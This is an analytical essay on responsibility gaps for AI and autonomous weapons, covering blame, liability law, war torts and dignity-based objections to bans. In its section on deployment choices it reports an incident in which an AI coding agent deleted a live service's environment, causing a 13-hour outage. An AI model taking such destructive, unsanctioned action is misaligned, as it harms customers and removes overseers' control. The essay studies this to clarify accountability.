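Responsibility gaps also have different causes, and they can appear even when the system doesn't learn. A large bureaucracy can lose track of who decided what without any software. When an American state hires a private company to automate welfare payments, commercial secrecy may prevent an explanation, and a more transparent algorithm would not change that.

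Closing one gap can therefore leave the others open. Suppose diagnostic software misses a patient's cancer and the hospital's insurer pays her promptly. She may still not know why the software missed it, the health ministry may have no way to find out, and the developers may have no plan to fix the fault. Compensation isn't on the list, though assigning blame often leads to it.

### Somebody chose to deploy it

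Another group of writers thinks the culpability gap is small or doesn't exist. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) distinguishes strong control, which is full and direct, from weak control, which can be partial or indirect. Matthias requires strong control for responsibility, but our ordinary practice doesn't. We blame a drunk driver who crashes but excuse a driver whose drink someone secretly drugged, although neither has control at the moment of the crash.

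On one view, whoever releases a system they know to be unpredictable has enough control to be blamed. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, attributes any responsibility gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Khomkhunsorn calls harm blameless when nobody intended it, nobody was careless and nobody could have prevented it, in which case there is no culprit to find.

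Somebody nearly always made a choice, but that person isn't necessarily to blame. Suppose a commander has to stop an attack and has two weapons. Artillery would hit civilians in one strike out of 100, and an autonomous weapon in one out of 1,000. She chooses the autonomous weapon, and it kills a family. She knew the risk, but artillery was ten times as likely to hit civilians. She should have to explain her decision, and she has a good explanation. She would deserve blame if she had ignored an even safer option.

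Sparrow could reply that an artillery shell lands on a family by accident, whereas the aircraft in his example has a reason for killing people who have surrendered. The victims' relatives lose the chance to see a killer on trial. That is a real loss, but people living near the target might accept it if it cut their risk of being killed to a tenth.

It can also be difficult to tell which choice mattered. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was supposed to fix a fault in a live service. It deleted the service's environment to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. But Amazon required two people to approve such changes and had never extended that rule to AI agents. The engineer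 and whoever was in charge of the rule both made choices, yet Amazon mentioned only the engineer's, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

### Accepting the blame in advance

If punishing commanders is unfair to them, one could ask for their consent first. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes "blank check" responsibility. Before a military uses autonomous weapons, a high-ranking person, such as a general or president, publicly agrees to take the blame for whatever the weapons do. The agreement must be voluntary and informed, and if nobody agrees, the military does not use the weapons.

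The proposal is meant to close the culpability gap by providing someone to punish. It also helps with active responsibility, since anyone about to sign has a strong reason to ask how the weapon performed in its tests. Champagne and Tonkens compare the signatory to a ship's captain, who answers for the crew's conduct as part of the job.

Their critics object that blame must follow from what a person did. Champagne and Tonkens reply that we can drop this assumption, because a free agreement connects the officer to the outcome even if nothing else does. But consent doesn't create guilt. If a man volunteered to serve his brother's prison sentence, nobody would think he had committed the crime. If the officer was careless in signing, she deserves blame for that without any special agreement. If she was careful, the agreement makes her punishment less unfair, but she still hasn't done anything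 to deserve it.

Armed forces may also fail to enforce the bargain. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people misjudged what they saw on video. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. If commanders escape punishment when people made every decision, they may also escape it when a machine decides, even if they have signed to accept the blame.

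Strict enforcement might instead make officers too cautious. An officer who would go to prison for a single mistake by a missile defence system, but get little credit for the ships it saved, might refuse to switch it on. Champagne and Tonkens suggest giving the signatory the praise as well as the blame. Most people would still need a great deal of praise to accept a small chance of prison.

### Sharing the blame

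The philosopher Seumas Miller would hold a group responsible rather than a volunteer. On his account, people act jointly when each does a part to achieve a shared end. Each is responsible for their own part and, together with the others, for the outcome. Miller (2025) gives the example of a drone strike on a man burying a bomb. A soldier reports him, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They are all jointly responsible for the killing. If the man had turned out to be a farmer and they had been careless, they would share the blame for his death.

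Miller's most useful idea is that institutions can create responsibilities that nobody had before. Suppose ten teams each build one component of a weapon, and each component has a 0.1% chance of causing a fatal error on a mission. Every team has met its target. The chance that at least one component fails is

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\%$$

which may be far too high, but no team was in charge of the total. If the ministry makes one official responsible for the combined risk before development starts, a weapon that is too dangerous becomes that official's failure. This closes a gap in active responsibility first, and the culpability gap shrinks as a result.

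The same approach works for fast systems. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, but he would sometimes allow a system that defends against a mass attack where a person can stop the whole engagement but has no time to judge each shot. The crew then answers for starting the engagement or failing to stop it, and the commanders answer for deploying the system. Schulzke similarly argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon.

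The usual objection to shared responsibility is that nobody feels responsible when everybody is. Miller responds by proposing that commanders be liable to heavier punishment than their subordinates and that, in serious cases, the unit or institution be prosecuted as well. This could work inside one army, where people have defined roles and a common purpose, but it is less convincing for commercial software. One company may train a general AI model, a second may adapt it and a hospital may buy the result. Their only common purpose may be that the product works, and they can assign duties to each other only by contract. An outside body would also have to hear the participants' explanations, because a group that judges itself does not provide public accountability.

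### Making the company pay

*Strict liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm whether or not one was at fault. The victim has to show only that the lift caused the loss, not that anyone could have foreseen its behaviour. Strict liability does not fully close any of the four gaps, but it compensates the victim, which blaming someone often does not, and it can give companies a reason to prevent the harm.

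Suppose a company could spend $300,000 on tests that would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is

$$(0.02 - 0.01) \times \$50\text{ million} = \$500{,}000$$

so the tests are worth buying. Whether a company that cares only about money will buy them depends on how much of the loss it expects to bear.

| The company's position | What it expects to save by testing | Does it test? |
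|---|---|---|
| Pays for the whole accident | $500,000 | Yes |
| Its customer has agreed to cover all losses | $0 | No |
| Only half of victims' claims would succeed | $250,000 | No |
| Has only $20 million and would go bankrupt | $200,000 | No |
| Fully insured, at the same price with or without tests | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium $500,000 lower if it tests | $500,000 | Yes |

The company tests only if it expects to bear at least 60% of the loss. The second row describes an indemnified firm, such as the weapons makers whose protection Cummings wants to abolish. The third row shows why rules of evidence matter. If victims can't prove what happened inside the software, a law that makes the company liable on paper may still not lead it to test.

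Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise several objections to relying on liability. It punishes no one for risky conduct that does no provable harm, it can draw attention away from blame and explanation, and a very rich company may simply pay. Matthias has come to a similar view. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

The last objection is weaker than the first two. In the example, a rich company saves $500,000 by testing, just as a poorer one does, so wealth alone doesn't remove the incentive to test. The danger that it won't test is greater when the payments are smaller than the harm, as fines often are, or when the company can make victims give up by prolonging the case. The first two objections are reasons to keep inspections and investigations alongside liability.

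Strict liability can also discourage a safer product if its competitor faces a more lenient rule. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 20 of every 1,000 patients, four of them through negligence, and software misses it in ten. If doctors pay only for negligence and the software's maker pays for every mistake, the doctors compensate four patients and the maker ten, even though the software makes half as many mistakes. A legislature could avoid this by compensating all the patients from one fund, with doctors and software makers contributing according to their error rates.

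### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends product liability to software, including AI, even if the customer only uses it over the internet. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules.

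Victims have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. This is easier than it used to be, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A maker that still controls its product through updates can't avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared after the sale.

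The directive has two limits that affect the cases in this report. Unless a member state has decided otherwise, a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence resembles Matthias's excuse but is narrower, because it isn't enough for the maker to show that it couldn't predict one particular error. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software, or the executive stuck on the 34th floor, would need to rely on another law.

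The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, would have helped the applicant. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's failure to follow the rules had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such claims depend on national law. Medsker and Virmani see the withdrawal and the delays to the AI Act as part of a wider retreat.

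Existing law can assign responsibility when the facts are simple. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, as it would have for a mistake on an ordinary web page. The passenger could easily show what the chatbot had told him and how much money he lost as a result, whereas few people harmed by a trading program or an autonomous weapon could trace their losses so easily.

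Insurers are divided about whether to take on these risks. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover, designed by the start-up Armilla, for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. A company might qualify for a payout if its chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when the insurer assessed it, but later only 85%.

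Insurance exclusions leave companies to bear more of their own losses, which encourages testing by those that can afford to pay. If a small company can't pay, its victims may get nothing. Insurance that depends on measured performance is better for both testing and compensation, because the insurer has a reason to check the software and victims have a source of payment. But insurers need enough data to set a price, and they worry that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

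### When a state should pay

Product law does little for people injured by a weapon in a foreign war. They can look to two other kinds of law, which *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines. Under the first, a state is responsible for any breach of the laws of war by its agents. Under the second, an individual can go to prison for a war crime, but only if the violation was serious and, usually, only if they acted with intent or knowledge.

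An unpredictable weapon makes it harder to hold either a commander or a state responsible. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who recklessly ignores a risk to civilians, without intending to harm them, commits a war crime. Failing to take the required precautions is not a war crime in itself. It is also unclear when an unintended strike counts as a breach by the state. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) adds that armed forces mostly use software alongside people rather than in place of them. It calls for rethinking the legal framework so that it doesn't make an accountability gap inevitable or put responsibility in the wrong place.

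In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy she called "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation instead of going to prison. A state would have to pay for serious violations of the laws of war caused by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody intended them. In Sparrow's example, the families of the surrendering soldiers could claim against the state without finding a guilty programmer or officer. Crootof later extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

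War torts would compensate victims, and they would improve public accountability if an independent tribunal heard the claims in public. They would not show that any individual was culpable. Crootof's proposal keeps war crimes trials for people who act with intent.

The main objection is practical. No court has general power to hear such claims, states are usually immune from lawsuits in one another's courts, and governments at war rarely volunteer to pay their enemies' citizens. States might also come to treat payment as permission to kill. A state with a defence budget of $900 billion that paid $1 million for each of 1,000 deaths would spend about 0.1% of it. This would hardly change its choice of weapons, though a public record of 1,000 successful claims might. States could start without a world court. The United States already makes condolence payments in some cases, at its discretion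 and without accepting legal liability, so a first step would be to make those payments a right, with published rules.

### What victims are owed besides money

The US government offered condolence payments to the relatives of the people it killed in Kabul. Even a generous payment would not meet Sparrow's requirement that relatives learn who decided and why. A settlement can make this harder if the family has to promise not to discuss the case.

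Some victims also want to see somebody punished. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people strongly want to punish a wrongdoer but no suitable one exists. They may then settle for punishing someone unsuitable, usually the operator. Victims have a right to an honest inquiry into whether anyone was at fault, but not to a culprit if nobody was. An organisation that pays them quickly to avoid that inquiry still owes them one.

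Compensation, investigation and blame can be handled separately, as they are in air travel. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate passengers' families for proven losses up to roughly $200,000 per passenger, even if it did nothing wrong. Accident investigators publish what happened without assigning blame, and prosecutors can bring charges if they find a crime. Families therefore don't have to wait for someone to be found at fault before they are paid, and accepting the money doesn't end the investigation. Britain has adopted much of this model for driverless cars, with insurers who pay first and inspectors who look for causes. Military accidents could be handled the same way, but the armed forces would have to let somebody else investigate and publish the findings.

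## Which ethical objections remain?

Many people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, and even if the state using it investigated every mistake and compensated the victims. Their central argument, set out in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), is that how a person dies matters as well as whether they die. Related objections arise to the use of AI in courts and hospitals, and to self-driving cars on streets where pedestrians never agreed to their presence.

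### Dignity

The philosopher Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that a machine ought not to decide to kill anyone. Tests can't settle this question, even if they show that a machine can apply the laws of war as well as a soldier does. A general can pass the authority to kill down to a colonel because the colonel can also take on the duty to consider the lives at stake that comes with it. A machine can't take on that duty, so in Asaro's view nobody may give it the authority.

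Asaro finds the same duty in the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians for the military advantage they bring. Suppose destroying a bridge would delay an enemy column by a day and probably kill four civilians. No formula determines how many lives a day's delay is worth. That takes judgment, and he thinks the law requires a person to make it, however good a machine's answers are.

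Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, is more concerned with the target, whom an autonomous weapon treats as an object to destroy and who has no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death sentence. Many lawyers think such sentences violate the right to life, because a legislature condemns in advance everyone who meets certain criteria, and no judge considers whether the particular defendant should die. The people who program or launch an autonomous weapon also decide who should die before they know the particular case.

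Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of a sense of shared humanity. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. The soldier was a lawful target, and a weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have shot him.

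But human control doesn't guarantee this kind of respect. According to the NPR report *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (WGCU), Ukrainian civilians say drones hunt them as they shop or go to school, and people fly those drones by remote control. "Dignity" also has several meanings (Sharkey, 2018), so two people can agree that it matters and disagree about whether a weapon violates it. The argument is most convincing as a case for leaving someone able to show mercy, though the value of that depends partly on how often people show it.

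### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to the way a machine reaches its decisions. The first part of their case, which John Danaher sets out and criticises in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), is that a computer can't exercise moral judgment because it follows rules. They argue that moral judgment can't be reduced to a list of rules, because any list eventually gives an answer that a sensible person can see is wrong. Danaher answers that programmers don't have to write the rules out, since a machine can learn from examples. His answer looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because today's language models can discuss an unfamiliar moral dilemma in detail, although nobody gave them a rule for every dilemma.

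The second part of their case would apply even to a machine that always reached the right answer. A tradition going back to Augustine holds that soldiers should fight with the right intentions. Many people would be uneasy about an army sending a man to kill if he felt nothing for anybody, even if he followed the rules of engagement perfectly. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think a machine is similar, because acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. They consider this a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but think large enough benefits could outweigh it.

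A machine that can't act for good reasons can't act for bad ones either, so it won't kill out of hatred or revenge. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that the objection that machines can't act for good reasons "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the same objection would favour replacing them with machines.

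Their new argument depends on what soldiers are capable of, whatever their motives. On their account, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be targeted in return for permission to target the enemy. They can give up this right only to someone who can have duties and who understands what a life is worth to the person living it, which would rule out an army of trained dogs as well as machines. A soldier who accepts that enemy soldiers may kill him hasn't accepted that they may send a machine to pick him out, just as a client who shows her accountant her financial papers hasn't agreed to let him send them to another firm.

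Such an agreement is hypothetical, though. Its terms are ones that soldiers could reasonably accept because both sides benefit from them. If machines recognised surrender better than people do, soldiers might reasonably prefer terms that allowed machines. Skerker and colleagues would reply that only a being with duties can hold the permission to kill. But the officer who sends the machine has duties, so their argument depends on whether the officer or the machine selects the target.

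### Bombs, mines and the commander's reasons

Any objection that relies only on an autonomous weapon's inability to understand what a life is fails, because a bomb doesn't understand this either. Asaro and Heyns can answer that a person chose the bomb's target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own. This answer works well for a bomb aimed at a particular building, but less well for an artillery barrage on a wood, because the gunners may not know who is among the trees.

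Mines are a poor precedent for defenders of autonomous weapons. The person who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines.

Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple weapon is only a tool, like a gun, and direct their objection at sophisticated machines. Their objection would not apply to a crude device that fires at anything warm, but it might apply if engineers taught the device to recognise surrender. The crude device is surely worse, so this objection can't be the main test of which weapons to allow.

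Another reply is that the reasons of the people who deploy the weapon are enough. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that near-future weapons "inherit their goals from us". MacIntosh (2017) thinks that deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier, because in both cases we delegate to an agent we don't then directly control.

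This is convincing for a narrow attack. If a commander has identified a column of tanks and knows how her weapon behaves, her reasons for attacking the column apply to each tank in it. Heyns largely agrees. He wants human deliberation somewhere in the decision, though not necessarily before every shot. He doesn't think machines under meaningful human control violate dignity.

The reply gets weaker as the commander knows less about whom the weapon will attack. If she sends it to spend nine hours searching a valley for armed men, she has a reason to attack armed men in general, but she hasn't considered the farmer who carries a rifle to protect his sheep. Davidovic's argument that defining a class of targets is no worse than naming an individual target doesn't help here, because it assumes the commander has equally good information in both cases.

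Heyns's comparison with the death penalty also has limits, because a prisoner can wait for a judge, while an armed man may be about to shoot. Missile defences normally attack missiles with nobody in them, so they can't violate anyone's dignity unless they make a mistake. The dignity objection is therefore weakest for some of the systems that leave people the least time to decide.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

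Danaher describes a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. If each attack kills one person, the machine would kill 15 fewer wrong targets in 100 attacks. Anyone who insists on using the soldier has to justify those 15 extra deaths. The dignity objection applies mainly to lawful targets, whom the soldier would have killed anyway. It is hard to see why how they die should matter more than 15 other people's lives.

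Some targets might also be safer facing a machine than a soldier. Heyns notes that a robot can wait until someone fires at it, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. Human conduct also isn't a high standard. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

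The case is much weaker when nobody has measured the difference. The ICRC considers it contentious to claim without evidence that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to civilians, and *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that many accounts that present these weapons as more humane are too idealised. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Soldiers with a 20% error rate will hit 20 wrong targets in 100 attacks. If a machine with a 5% error rate is so cheap that the army makes 1,000 attacks with it instead, it will hit 50.

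Asaro argues that if a machine can distinguish civilians from soldiers more accurately than people can, it should advise the person who decides. This combines the machine's accuracy with human judgment when there is time for both. It doesn't help a crew with two seconds to decide on each missile, and even with more time, automation bias may lead the person to accept the machine's advice without question.

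### Courts, welfare and medicine

Asaro makes a similar claim about courts. He understands due process as the right to question the rules, and whether they fit the case, before a person who can understand the argument. He would not replace a judge with a machine, however accurate. Heyns thinks people would reject computer judges even if lawyers couldn't tell their rulings from a human judge's.

In welfare, explanation and appeal can satisfy much of this claim. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by averaging people's annual income. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits. The system would have treated her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work, and demanded money back. A clear explanation would have revealed the mistake, and an official could have cancelled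 the debt. But the scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, many of whom paid.

An appeal gives people what Asaro wants only if the official can decide that the rule is wrong or doesn't fit the case, rather than just check the arithmetic. The appeal also has to come before the agency stops someone's benefits, because she may not be able to afford food while she waits. An agency could let software approve claims and leave refusals to people, since few applicants would object to an approval made without a human.

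The claim to a human decision is stronger when someone could be imprisoned, because no appeal can give back time spent locked up. But insisting on a judge may mean that more people are wrongly jailed. Suppose judges wrongly jail 100 of every 1,000 defendants awaiting trial, and software would wrongly jail 50. A court could instead release everyone the software recommends releasing and have a judge decide the other cases. Nobody would go to jail without a human decision, though the court might release some people whom a judge would rightly have held.

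In medicine, patients usually make the important decision themselves, such as what to do about a disease detected by the eye test described earlier. A human decision matters more when someone overrides the patient. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a nurse who refuses a chief physician's order to medicate an unwilling patient because the patient doesn't strictly need the drug. A hospital could program a robot with a rule against forcing inessential treatment, but patients would lose someone who might refuse for a reason that the people who wrote the rule never considered.

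### People who never agreed

Pedestrians don't meaningfully consent to driverless cars by going for a walk, because they can avoid sharing the street with the cars only by staying at home. A patient, by contrast, can decline the eye test, and a passenger can decline a driverless taxi.

The objection that pedestrians never consented to driverless cars has little force if the cars injure fewer of them than human drivers do, as Waymo's record suggests. The cars would then reduce a risk that pedestrians already faced without being asked. The objection has more force while a company's record is short, because its first cars are partly an experiment. The first driverless taxis involved everyone who lived on their routes, whereas the trial of the eye test enrolled 900 volunteers.

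No company could get every pedestrian's permission to run self-driving cars, and if it had to, a single refusal would keep them off the road. Governments rely on public approval instead. An elected body can decide which risks a community will accept, set conditions and hear objections. But people who object still haven't consented, and the body's approval means less if the people most at risk have little say.

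In August 2023 a California state commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because the cars had obstructed firefighters. Less than eight weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The commission may have judged the average risk correctly, but it overruled the city government whose residents faced that risk.

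Fair distribution of risk matters more when the people exposed have no say. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of lethal robots but think it is crucial that the robots redistribute risk fairly. Suppose an attack by soldiers would kill ten of them and five civilians, while using robots instead would kill eight civilians. Total deaths would fall from 15 to eight, but civilians, who never volunteered for the fight, would be in more danger. The lack of consent is much easier to excuse when a new system leaves every exposed group at least as safe as before.

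### Refusing to use a system

A government can also refuse to use a system at all. Refusal doesn't depend on an operator or monitor reacting in time, though somebody still has to enforce it.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes two treaty prohibitions. One would cover weapons that by their nature act without meaningful human control, such as learning systems with unpredictable effects. The other would cover weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. Human Rights Watch argues that these weapons violate dignity and could discriminate by race or sex. The NPR report gives the example of a drone swarm programmed to kill everyone who speaks a certain language.

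Both proposals have precedents. The treaty on anti-personnel mines bans those that a victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control, so the ban depends on who makes the decision to detonate. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them.

The case for banning unpredictable weapons is strong. Nobody can foresee every mistake a weapon will make, so a weapon should count as unpredictable only if tests can't establish how often it goes wrong and how badly. A commander can use a known error rate, such as 1%, to compare a weapon with the alternatives. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, she can't make that comparison, because its test results describe an earlier version. The ban would no longer apply to a weapon if engineers made it predictable.

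A ban on weapons that target people is more controversial. In *The Case for Banning Killer Robots* (Communications of the ACM), the roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that present civilian casualties are "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and that technology should reduce them. Under Strawser's *principle of unnecessary risk*, commanders also shouldn't expose their own soldiers to deadly danger without good reason. Even Heyns, who wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, thinks commanders may have a duty to use technology that improves targeting. If an autonomous weapon were the most accurate one available, a ban would force commanders to use a weapon that killed more civilians.

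Such a duty probably exists, but it rarely requires a machine to choose which people to kill. Remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, and the ICRC finds the argument from soldiers' safety unconvincing except where people can't respond fast enough, as in missile defence. A person on foot usually moves slowly enough for an operator to take a second look. If an enemy jams the signal, a drone can still finish an attack on a target that its operator has already chosen. In some cases, jamming may prevent anyone from choosing a target and leave shelling the area as the only alternative. A ban could lead to more civilian deaths in those cases, and its supporters should admit this.

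*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues that campaigners should put dignity first. The practical advantage is that better accuracy wouldn't remove the justification for a ban, as it would if the ban were based on the weapons' poor accuracy. But if the weapons became much more accurate, supporters would have to explain why dignity was worth the additional deaths that a ban would cause.

### What a ban should depend on

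Governments should compare the harm a system would probably do with the harm of going without it, rather than judge it only by how much harm it can do. A missile defence and a drone that hunts people can both kill, but a navy that refused to use the missile defence might lose a ship and everyone aboard.

Whether the harm is reversible matters more in civilian life than in war, because the civilian alternative is usually a slower decision by a person. A platform can normally restore a wrongly deleted post, so it can reasonably let software delete first and hear appeals later, but a court can't do this with prison sentences. In war, using a weapon and refusing to use it can both lead to deaths, so reversibility often won't settle which to choose.

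The most useful test is often who is put at risk. A missile defence on the open sea mainly protects its own crew and attacks objects, whereas a weapon that searches a town for people endangers residents who never agreed to it and may gain nothing from it. Governments should first ban weapons that select people as targets where civilians live, and weapons whose error rates nobody can establish. They could still allow missile defences under strict limits.

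The hardest case is a reliable weapon that targets soldiers in an empty desert. No civilians are at risk, so the remaining objections are about dignity and whether the weapon can recognise surrender. Where remote control still works, an army would lose little by refusing to use such a weapon, which is a good reason to ban it even if the dignity argument is uncertain. If jamming made remote control useless, the army would lose much more by refusing, and the decision would depend on how much weight people give to dignity.
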